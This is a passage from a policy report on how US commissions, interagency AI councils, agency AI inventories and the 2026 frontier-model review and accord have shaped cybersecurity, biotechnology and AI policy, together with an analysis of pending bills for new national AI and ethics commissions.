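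CSC 2.0 sorts recommendations into five groups. "Implemented" means that Congress has passed the recommendation, the President has issued an order or officials have taken some other definitive action. "Nearing implementation" covers recommendations that are partly in force or have a clear path to approval. "On track" is a much looser category that includes proposals legislators or officials are only considering. The table gives Ma's percentages for the 82 recommendations in the March 2020 report.

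| Status | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 22.0 | 30.5 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.4 |
| Nearing implementation | 13.4 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 31.7 | 34.1 |
| On track | 43.9 | 26.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Progress limited | 15.9 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| Significant barriers | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The share of recommendations implemented more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, then fell for the first time, from 39 of the 82 to 29. Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in 'unprecedented setback'* (2025) reported a regression of roughly 13%, which is the drop in percentage points after rounding. The number of implemented recommendations fell by about a quarter.

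Ma attributed the setback mainly to staff and funding cuts and to vacant senior posts. The administration had proposed cutting the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyber defense agency, by nearly 17% and its workforce by about a third. House appropriators approved a 5% budget cut. The table tracks five recommendations through October 2025.

| Recommendation | How the government adopted it | What happened next |
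|---|---|---|
| A cyber bureau at the State Department | The department opened it in April 2022, and Congress wrote it into the defense act for 2023 | Its top post had been vacant since January 2025, and it lost staff and money |
| A stronger center for cyber threat intelligence | The Biden administration re-established one | The intelligence director announced its closure in August 2025 |
| A plan to keep the economy running after a major attack | The defense act for 2021 required one | The administration sent a plan in 2023 that largely dismissed Congress's concerns |
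| A security label for consumer devices | The Federal Communications Commission launched one in January 2025 | Its chairman paused the program that June to investigate the company running it |
| A national cyber exercise every two years | The defense act for 2021 required one | The requirement remained in force |

CSC 2.0 applies its definitions with some judgment, as in its scoring of the State Department's bureau. Congress had not repealed the law authorizing the bureau, so the recommendation still counted as implemented under the written definition. Ma lowered it to partial implementation because the bureau could no longer do its work properly. That is sensible, but it makes the scores harder to compare from year to year. If earlier reviewers had looked as closely at staffing and funding, the 2024 figure might have been lower and the decline smaller.

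Some recommendations never made progress. Congress showed no interest in creating a single cybersecurity committee in each chamber, because that would have taken jurisdiction from existing committees. It also did not revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had stopped funding in 1995.

### The biotechnology commission's results

The biotechnology commission began sending Congress draft provisions before it had finished its main report. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024) traced several parts of the fiscal year 2025 defense act to proposals the commission made in May 2024. Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *FY 2025 NDAA Includes Biotechnology Provisions*, explained that one of these parts requires the Defense Department to publish a biotechnology roadmap every year, including an assessment of its workforce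 needs and of what prevents it from using the technology.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published its main report on April 8, 2025, with 49 recommendations in six priority areas. The commissioners warned that China was close to dominating biotechnology and that the United States had three years to respond. They asked for at least $15 billion over five years. The report also covered biosafety, military ethics and simpler regulation.

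The biotechnology commission's main proposal for organizing the government was a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. Soon after the commission's report appeared, legislators introduced a bill to create the office. The commission was still arguing for it in the summer of 2026. Senator Young called for someone who "has the president's ear" that September in Maddox (2026), *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*.

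Congress was quicker to create an office inside the Pentagon. The 2026 defense act directed the department to set up a Biotechnology Management Office, write a strategy for emerging biotechnologies and increase domestic manufacturing, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act*. *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA*, an analysis from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, linked the act's provisions to the urgency of the commission's advice.

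The commission's own totals, from NSCEB (2026) and an earlier newsletter, NSCEB (2026), run to August 1, 2026.

| What the commission counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Recommendations that had seen bipartisan legislative action in either chamber | 40 |
| Separate bipartisan bills containing its recommendations | 32 |
| Recommendations enacted in full or in part | 25, through 26 provisions |
| Recommendations included in White House executive actions | 9 |

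The commission counted 21 provisions signed into law by the end of 2025 and five more in the first seven months of 2026. Others were pending in July, when the Armed Services Committees of both chambers put biotechnology provisions into their defense bills for 2027. These provisions included research prizes, wider use of a Pentagon industrial fund, and an audit of whether military product specifications unfairly exclude materials made with biotechnology.

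In a report that summer, the House Appropriations Committee directed the White House budget office to report on biotechnology spending across the government and on gaps and overlaps in regulation. The 2010 synthetic biology commission had requested similar reviews from the White House and received almost nothing. Directions in committee reports do not bind agencies as a statute does, though the biotechnology commission said they have the weight of law. Agencies still seldom ignore the committees that set their budgets.

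The authority of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) ends on December 31, 2026. During its last year, the commission visited states, reaching 27 by early September, and met with companies, universities and local officials. It began publishing discussion drafts of bills for legislators to use after it closed, and asked each of its supporters to choose one new action for 2027. In November it was still issuing analyses and statements, including one on a new rule about American investment abroad, which is listed on NSCEB's *News & Resources* page.

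### Commissions that count their own results

The people who compiled these totals all had a reason to want them high. The biotechnology commission's staff counted their own successes. CSC 2.0 is a private project, but it exists to promote the Solarium commission's recommendations, and a former chair of that commission advises it. The AI commission closed without a comparable yearly review, so the evidence of its influence is limited to scattered examples.

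The commissions' success rates depend heavily on what is counted. Congress has enacted 25 of the biotechnology commission's recommendations at least in part, which is about half of the 49 in its 2025 report. Solarium's rate is 35%, but it would be about 70% if it included recommendations "nearing implementation." The biotechnology commission's rate is only rough because the 25 may include some advice from before the 2025 report.

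Many provisions are also small. A briefing requirement or a new office counts as one. Introduced bills are even weaker evidence, because any legislator can introduce one and the commission's own members do. In September 2026 Young, Bice and Khanna were among the sponsors of two bills to protect biotechnology and biological data as critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026). In an earlier statement carried by Capitol Releases, Khanna praised a defense bill for including many of the commission's recommendations.

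It is also hard to know which actions a commission caused. In 2026 the National Science Foundation announced $400 million for a network of laboratories that scientists can operate remotely with AI. The biotechnology commission pointed out that it had recommended such a network. But the foundation presented the program as part of the government's Genesis Mission, an initiative to use AI in science, so it may have made the investment for reasons unrelated to the commission.

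CSC 2.0's reports address part of this objection by giving a status for every recommendation, including those that failed. The 2025 edition recorded a large loss. CPO Magazine noted that this edition departed from the project's earlier general support for Trump administration policies, so partisanship alone is unlikely to explain the finding. Readers can check most entries against a public law or order.

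The 2025 report's summary is more favorable than its data. Ma wrote that the government had fully or nearly implemented more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, including those from the commission's later papers. But the same report lists 42 as implemented and 37 as nearing implementation, which together make 68%.

An outside organization would be a more independent scorer, as the Wilson Center was for the synthetic biology recommendations. But it would need a funder willing to support years of tracking old recommendations. Congress could give the work to the GAO, which would still have to decide how much a partly implemented recommendation should count.

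### Spending and restraint

Critics can object that defense bills reward proposals to buy, build and fund things but offer little to people who want to limit a technology, and the lists of provisions partly support them. In one list, NSCEB highlighted an extra $157 million for a synthetic biology laboratory at the Naval Research Laboratory. Its *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* covered biotechnology in a House committee's bill for 2027, including a report on training in the field for federal scientists and people leaving the military.

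Solarium's proposals for private companies made less progress. The commissioners wanted companies that assemble finished technology products to be liable for security flaws. President Biden took a step in that direction in January 2025 by ordering federal software contractors to submit proof of secure development, but Trump removed that requirement in June. Ma found no meaningful federal action on a proposal to limit foreign influence through online political advertising.

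The defense act can still impose limits. The act for 2026 included the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal dealings with certain foreign biotechnology suppliers. It also required the Pentagon to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to forecast the development of advanced AI, including systems that could do most human jobs, and to write policies for reducing its risks. According to Lawfare, another section required the National Security Agency to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage.

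Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* called the act's framework for AI safeguards "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance, which listed specific risks and ways to reduce them. But the article credited Congress with establishing that the rules for national security AI are partly up to legislators. The 2024 guidance let agencies waive its safeguards, and a later President could withdraw it.

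Committee jurisdiction explains much of this pattern. The Armed Services Committees write the defense bill and oversee the Pentagon, so they can assign the Pentagon duties directly. A rule for civilian companies usually falls under another committee, whose leaders may object to losing control of it. In March 2022 Congress enacted a Solarium proposal that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but it did so in a government spending law. Commissions that want limits on private companies can still offer draft legislative text, but they may need to get it into a different bill.

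The commissions' recommendations also depend on their mandates. Congress asked the biotechnology commission how to advance the technology and keep it secure for the country. Its report put the development of biosafety tools under the heading "out-innovate our strategic competitors." A commission asked to examine harm to patients or workers would probably have sent the same committees different recommendations.

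### Industry members on the AI commission

Several of the AI commission's members worked for companies that sold AI or the computing power to run it. Safra Catz, named in Defense Daily's *AI Commission Adopts Recommendations To Strengthen Roles Of DoD, Intelligence CTOs*, was chief executive of Oracle. Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft and Andrew Moore led AI work at Google's cloud division. The commission's March 2020 recommendations began with more federal spending on AI research and faster use of AI in the Defense Department, both of which would enlarge the market for those companies' services.

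Schmidt's position drew the most attention. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had invested in AI companies while he was chair and that the public had not been able to see his financial disclosures. It found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that these companies had much of the country's expertise and a commission without them might have given impractical advice. The commissioners could not award contracts or spend program money. Elected legislators chose most of them, knew where they worked, and decided which proposals to enact. Work and other members had spent their careers in government or research. The recommendations included a section on ethical and responsible AI.

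These replies show that the industry members had no final say, but the concern remains because a commission that supplies bill text decides which options legislators see first. Unanimous votes are also weak evidence of independence when many members would benefit from a larger market. The 2020 court ruling opened the commission's meetings to the public, but the discussions do not reveal what members own.

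In 1974, Congress limited researchers to a minority of the National Commission's seats, but it set no such limit on industry members of the AI commission. Congress could have set one, or required members to disclose their investments publicly, and still included people from the leading companies.

The biotechnology commission also has members from industry, and companies support parts of its program. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, endorsed five bills that reflected the commission's recommendations. Four dealt with biological data or scaling up production, and the fifth with biosecurity. Companies may sincerely support these bills and also profit from them, so their endorsement is weak evidence that a bill is good policy.

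### A proposed quantum commission

In May 2025 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ben Ray Luján proposed a similar commission for quantum information science, which uses the behavior of very small particles for computing, sensing and communication. Their bill, the *Quantum Leadership in Emerging Applications and Policy Act of 2025*, closely follows the biotechnology commission's mandate, repeating the phrase "methods, means, and investments" and adding economic security to national security.

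The quantum commission would have twelve members and belong to the legislative branch. The chair and the senior minority member of one committee in each chamber would each appoint one legislator and one outside expert. The four party leaders of the House and Senate would each appoint one member. The commission would send Congress and the President an interim report after one year and a final report after two. Agencies would have to supply the information it requested, and the Commerce Department would appoint a liaison officer and could lend it staff and money.

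The bill addresses the kind of deadlock over appointments that delayed the bioethics committee of the 1980s. Leaders would have 45 days to appoint members. Any leader who missed the deadline would lose the right to fill the remaining seats, and the commission would shrink by that number. A deadlock could therefore leave the commission smaller or less balanced, but could not stop it from meeting.

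Other parts of the bill are drafted less carefully. It gives the head of a House committee on "Commerce, Science, and Transportation" a share of the power to choose the chair, but the House has no such committee. The commission could accept donated services, goods and property, but not money, from outside the federal government. It would have to document these gifts and avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. The bill does not limit how many of the outside experts may come from quantum companies. It will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

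## Interagency councils and agency inventories for AI, 2018 to 2026

The AI commission that Congress created in 2018 concentrated on national security and had no mandate to survey how every agency used AI. Federal officials coordinated AI use across agencies through interagency councils, and agencies began to publish yearly inventories of how they used AI. A national AI commission would have to review both the councils and the inventories. In 2025 GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten executive branch groups that oversaw AI or advised on it.

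### The bodies at work in late 2026

| Body | Main work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Select Committee on AI (2018) | Coordinating federal AI research | No visible part in the year's main decisions |
| National AI Initiative Office (2021) | Supporting the research program | No visible part in the year's main decisions |
| Chief AI Officers Council (2024) | Agencies' own use of AI | Active |
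| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2023, since renamed) | Testing companies' models | Active, with no permanent director |
| Super Intelligence Force (2026) | Policy on AI's risks and opportunities | Active until about February 12, 2027 |

The Select Committee belongs to the White House's National Science and Technology Council. According to the council's *Charter of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, its purpose is to make federal AI research more effective. The charter reserves no seat for a civilian regulator such as the FDA, though the committee's leaders can add agencies. Congress created the National AI Initiative Office in the defense act for 2021 to support the same research. The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI names more than a dozen officials but gives no task to the committee or the office.

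The Chief AI Officers Council deals with the government's own use of AI. The White House budget office (OMB) convened it in 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In April 2025, an OMB memorandum ordered that a council be convened within 90 days. The council will close after five years unless OMB's director extends it, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan called the council the "primary venue" for coordinating agencies' adoption of AI, but MeriTalk could find no current information on its members or functions.

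The CAIO Council's *About CAIOC* page describes a forum where agencies coordinate their use of AI and share templates and technical resources. The federal chief information officer, an OMB official, chairs it. According to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), the council coordinated the governance of AI across agencies under Biden, while the Trump administration has concentrated on faster adoption. The Trump administration also took down the public list of chief AI officers. Reporters at FedScoop, a government technology news site, could identify only 17 of the roughly two dozen on the council.

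The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Under voluntary agreements, the center tests major developers' models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

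The administration hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

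The center had also stopped publishing its evaluations, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics feared the White House would alter or suppress findings the industry disliked, while others thought closeness to the President might bring the center more attention and money. On October 16 the center, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions without instructions, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

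Trump announced the newest body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. At its first meeting, on October 15, it adopted a charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to report on AI risk. The panel will examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force has 120 days to finish its own report. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches.

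### Dated tasks in the 2023 order

Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) set more than 100 requirements for agencies. Many specified an official and a deadline counted in days from October 30, 2023.

| Task | Deadline | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators of critical infrastructure assess AI risks in their sectors | 90 days, then yearly | The yearly duty ended |
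| Commerce Department requires developers of the most powerful models to report on safety tests | 90 days | The duty ended |
| OMB issues guidance on agencies' use of AI | 150 days | OMB replaced the guidance in April 2025 |
| NIST publishes guidelines for safe AI development | 270 days | Published guidelines stayed available |

The order created a White House AI Council to see that agencies carried out the order's tasks on time. After 90, 180 and 270 days, the White House reported that agencies had completed every action due by then. Much of this work consisted of reports and guidance, so completing it did not show that agencies had changed their practices. In 2024, GAO did a narrower, independent check of 13 of the order's management and hiring requirements and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them.

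Agencies did far better on the 2023 tasks than in responding to the synthetic biology commission's seven reviews, which had similar deadlines. The 2023 tasks had the advantage of being instructions from a sitting President whose staff tracked their completion. That advantage disappeared when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The revocation could not undo finished work, and it did not affect duties required by another law, including the AI inventories.

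### What agencies must list

Trump first required the inventories in a December 2020 executive order. Congress wrote the requirement into law through the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense act for 2023, and OMB writes the yearly instructions, as the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* explains. Each agency publishes its own list, and OMB combines them.

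An entry can describe a tool that an agency is planning, piloting, using or has retired. Agencies must mark "high-impact" uses, the riskier ones that need minimum safeguards, such as a risk assessment, before they can operate. The public lists leave out a good deal:

- The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report.
- Agencies generally omit basic and applied research unless it aims to produce a tool for the agency itself.
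- For common commercial software, agencies certify that they use it instead of listing every case. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) called individual reports on such products "impracticable," but it still required them for high-impact uses.

The inventories cover only the government's own use of AI. A commission with a full survey mandate would also need to know how agencies regulate companies that build or sell AI.

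### How well agencies complied

Early compliance was poor. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tried to establish the status of every requirement in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the executive orders of 2019 and 2020. The study also searched for the required documents at more than 200 agencies. It could confirm implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements from public sources. About 88% of the agencies examined had not published a required plan identifying their authority to regulate AI, and roughly half had not published an inventory. The 40% figure may be too low because a search of public sources misses work that agencies did privately. The missing inventories still count as noncompliance, since agencies were supposed to publish them.

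In December 2023 GAO reported on AI inventories at 23 large agencies. Twenty had submitted inventories, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses in total, but only five agencies gave complete information for every entry. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

The newest inventories, for 2025, came out late. OMB moved the publication deadline from December to January 28, 2026, because of the government shutdown. The EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) dates its first release to February 10 and lists revised files from April and May. The combined inventory contained 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported a 105% increase from 1,757 uses the year before, whereas FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported nearly 70%. The second figure fits the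 2024 total of 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*.

Part of the growth came from a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 after it began including research projects it had previously left out, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, the total still rose by about half. The President's Commission pressed the housing department to correct its answer to the 1980 survey. Nobody has comparable responsibility for questioning an agency's AI inventory, although GAO can audit one.

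The label "high-impact" depends even more on an agency's own judgment. A use qualifies only if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies first presumed that 110 uses were high-impact and then decided they were not, and many gave this test as the reason. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said the wording could be a loophole, because most such systems inform a human who makes the final decision. She thought it would be easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all.

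High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, compared with about 16% for the equivalent categories in 2024. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the minimum safeguards to these uses or stop them. Around the deadline, several agencies changed their lists, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. Parts of the Justice Department had not finished the required assessments when FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* described its inventory. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which reported more high-impact uses than any other agency, published less about its safeguards than the year before.

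The inventories are still useful. They show, for example, that part of the health department uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders on diversity programs. A commission could start from such entries and ask for the records behind them.

### The June 2026 order on frontier models

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, deals with "frontier" models, the most capable ones that companies build. The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a voluntary review with developers. It was to work as follows:

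1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model."
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyber operations.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners."
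4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the order does not set a waiting period before public release. It also states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The test covers only cyber capabilities, while the Commerce center's agreements also cover biological and chemical risks. The order provides for consulting NIST but leaves the decision to the NSA.

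The 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials had finished the framework, and on August 4 they reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The order had classified the test but not the framework, which was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Outsiders therefore cannot check which safeguards apply when officials handle a company's model, or whether the reviews have changed any release.

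In September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement, a one-page accord signed by six companies. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee both, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Members of the task force met the signers in early December and agreed on dates. The companies are to form the teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These are the clearest deadlines so far, though the companies set no penalty for missing them.

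Sanger (2026) noted in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the accord closely followed the pledges Biden obtained in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known they would not be enough and had therefore issued the 2023 order.

### Speed and access against independence

Officials produced the frontier model framework in about two months. They could work quickly partly because the framework was voluntary and unpublished, so it needed no public comments or agreement on binding text. Even so, a new commission would probably have spent those two months waiting for its members to be appointed.

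Officials also have access to information that outsiders would struggle to get. The NSA can compare a company's unreleased model with classified knowledge of cyberattacks, and a chief AI officer can find out which office bought a tool and why. Commissioners would need security clearances to see the classified material and the agency's cooperation to learn about the purchase.

The weakness is that the same people promote AI, set the rules and report on the results. OMB presses agencies to adopt AI faster, writes the inventory instructions, chairs the council of AI officers and publishes the totals. The task force's risk study has a similar problem. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, David Sacks is leading the study. He was Trump's chief AI adviser until earlier in 2026, so he may have to judge policies he helped make. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan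 Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

These bodies also depend heavily on one President. Trump called off a signing planned for May 21 because he disliked an earlier text of the frontier model order, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, and agencies had no order to carry out until he approved another. The inventories have lasted through two changes of administration, partly because Congress required them by statute, although OMB can still change what they reveal. Congress has not authorized the task force, and Representative Lori Trahan criticized it for that. The task force will send its findings to Trump and his chief of staff, and Congress has not required anyone to publish them or act on them.

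## Proposals for a national AI commission, 2023 to 2026

The AI councils of 2026 consist mostly of officials who set or carry out the policies they review. Since 2023 members of Congress have proposed three commissions that would bring in outsiders. The *National AI Commission Act* (2023) called for a review of how the government oversees and regulates AI. The *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* concerns jobs and the economy, and the *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*, introduced in July 2026, concerns the ethics of AI and other new technologies. Each commission would belong to the legislative branch, and agencies would have to give it information on request. By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills.

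| | National AI Commission Act | Economy of the Future Commission Act | Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | H.R. 4223 | S. 4046 and H.R. 8345 | S. 5130 |
| Members | 20 | 10 voting, 4 nonvoting | 17 |
| Who appoints them | President 8, party leaders in Congress 12 | Party leaders in Congress; the nonvoting members sit by virtue of their offices | President 5, Congress 12 |
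| Time to appoint | 45 days | 45 days | 180 days |
| Reports due | 6, 12 and 24 months after the last appointment | 7 and 13 months after enactment | Every year |
| Subpoenas | No | Yes | No |
| Money | None | $5.25 million in all | $2 million a year for 2027 to 2031 |
| Closing date | 30 days after the last report | 120 days after the final report | October 1, 2032 |
| Agencies must reply | No | Four departments must assess the final report within 60 days | No |

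A fourth bill, the *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026), covers a related subject. Senators Dave McCormick, John Hickenlooper, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich introduced it on June 4. The existing House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy has a similar name, but it is a group of House members and not a fixed-term commission. In June 2026 it rejected a bipartisan draft law on AI as too weak for "the enormity of the moment" in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026).

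### The 2023 bill on AI oversight

Representatives Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced H.R. 4223 on June 20, 2023. Their commission would have examined how responsibility for AI is spread across agencies, whether the agencies have the capacity to carry it out, and how well their approaches align. Neither of the 2026 bills directs a commission to conduct this survey. The commission would then have recommended any new government structures it thought necessary, including a possible overseer for powerful general-purpose systems. It would also have sorted uses of AI by risk, from minimal to unacceptable.

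The appointments were designed to produce ten members from each party. Each party's leader in each chamber would choose three members. The President would choose the other eight, four of them from lists supplied by the opposing party's most senior leader in each chamber. Each list would have five names, and the President would pick two. The bill did not say how the commission would vote or break a tie.

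The bill required members to have a background in AI or computer science, civil society, industry and the workforce, or government, and no one background could supply a majority. Up to ten members could therefore have come from AI companies. The limit also did not guarantee any seats for workers, because the bill grouped them with industry.

Because of a flaw in the deadlines, a single missing appointment could have kept the commission open indefinitely without a report ever falling due. The first report was due six months after all members were appointed, each later deadline depended on the report before it, and the closing date depended on the last report. The commission could have met with a seat empty, but the six months would not have started until someone filled it.

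The bill required agencies to supply information but did not let the commission issue subpoenas. If the commission could not get documents or testimony, it was to notify the relevant congressional committees and "appropriate investigative authorities." The commission could borrow agency staff, but the bill provided no money. The final report was to propose a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework," which would have bound companies only if Congress or an agency adopted it. The bill did not require Congress, agencies or anyone else to respond to the report.

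The House assigned H.R. 4223 to its Science Committee, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. By July 2026, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would regulate companies directly by requiring developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to shut their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

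### The 2026 bill on jobs and the economy

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced S. 4046 on March 11, 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, later introduced the House companion, according to *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The official record of the House bill, the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*, dates it to April 16 and lists five committees responsible for parts of it.

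The commission would recommend laws to deal with the economic changes that AI causes. Its subjects would include schools, job training, unemployment support, the energy that data centers use, safety rules for self-driving vehicles, and standards for evaluating how federal agencies adopt AI. The bill does not include a review of how the government tests advanced models or keeps them under control, so the commission could report on time without answering most of the 2023 bill's questions.

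Four of the ten voting members would be sitting legislators, one chosen by each party leader in each chamber. The other six would be outside experts in AI, education, retraining or taxation. The deputy secretaries of Education, Labor, Commerce and the Treasury would take part without a vote, which avoids the constitutional problem that led officials on the Solarium Commission to lose their votes.

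The Senate majority leader and the Speaker would each appoint three members, and the minority leaders two each. When one party controls both chambers, its leaders would choose six of the ten. The bill calls for "consensus" recommendations, but a majority of the members voting could adopt one without support from the other party's appointees. Republicans would have had the larger share when Warner and Rounds introduced the bill, and Democrats would have it if the next Congress passed the same text.

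The bill's conflict-of-interest rule is much stricter than the one for the AI commission Congress created in 2018. A leader may not appoint anyone with "any personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. Read literally, this would exclude employees of AI companies and probably anyone who owned their shares. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* lists Google, IBM and Workday among the bill's backers, along with several universities and think tanks. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, called the bill "an important first step."

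The commission would have unusual power to collect evidence. Its two co-chairs, one from each party, could sign subpoenas, and anyone who defied one would face the penalties for contempt of Congress. The public might see little of this evidence, because the bill exempts the commission from both the Federal Advisory Committee Act and the Freedom of Information Act. The bill also appropriates the $5.25 million budget directly, so the commission would not need a separate spending law.

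Both report deadlines run from enactment, so late appointments would shorten the study. The first report would have to estimate how AI will change employment 5 and 10 years after enactment in each of the roughly one thousand industries at the most detailed level of the federal classification. It would be due seven months after enactment, and up to two of those months could pass before the commission's first meeting. The bill requires the commission to state how confident it is in the estimates.

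Within 60 days of the final report, the Secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce, Labor and Education would each have to send Congress an assessment of it. This is weaker than a forcing clause because a Secretary could assess the report in general terms without accepting or rejecting any recommendation. The rule suits this commission better than the one in the 2023 bill because this commission would address its recommendations mainly to Congress, which would have no duty to answer.

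### The human dignity commission

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate bill that a bioethics advocacy group welcomed in July as a revival of the President's Council on Bioethics. They argue in the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the bill, *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*, that individual agencies may consider ethical questions within their own fields but no institution is dedicated to them. The proposed commission would hold hearings, issue advisory opinions, and report each year to the President and two congressional committees. Members could publish dissenting views.

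The bill requires the commission to uphold the dignity of the human person as "unique, embodied, and endowed with a rational and moral nature," regardless of a person's capability or condition, and to encourage humility about "technological mastery over human nature." Bush's Council also considered moral questions, but his order required it to set out competing positions rather than defend one. The new commission's prescribed position could draw it into disputes over embryo research, a subject close to the one that deadlocked appointments to the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee in the 1980s.

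Each party in Congress would choose six members. The President would choose five more and would not have to include anyone from the other party, so his party could hold 11 of the 17 seats. Members would serve five-year terms and could be removed only for cause. Nine members would make a quorum, so the commission could still work if a seat stayed empty after 180 days.

Every member would need expertise in philosophy, ethics, civil rights, religion, social sciences, science, technology, medicine or law. This list does not guarantee a seat for anyone who has built an AI system, although a developer could qualify under science or technology. Without one, the commission might misjudge what AI systems can do or what a company could realistically change. But the industry members of the 2018 AI commission had an interest in the federal spending they recommended. The proposed commission could question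 developers at hearings without giving them a vote, but it could not compel them to testify. The bill's only requirement on conflicts of interest is a public policy, which the commission would write itself.

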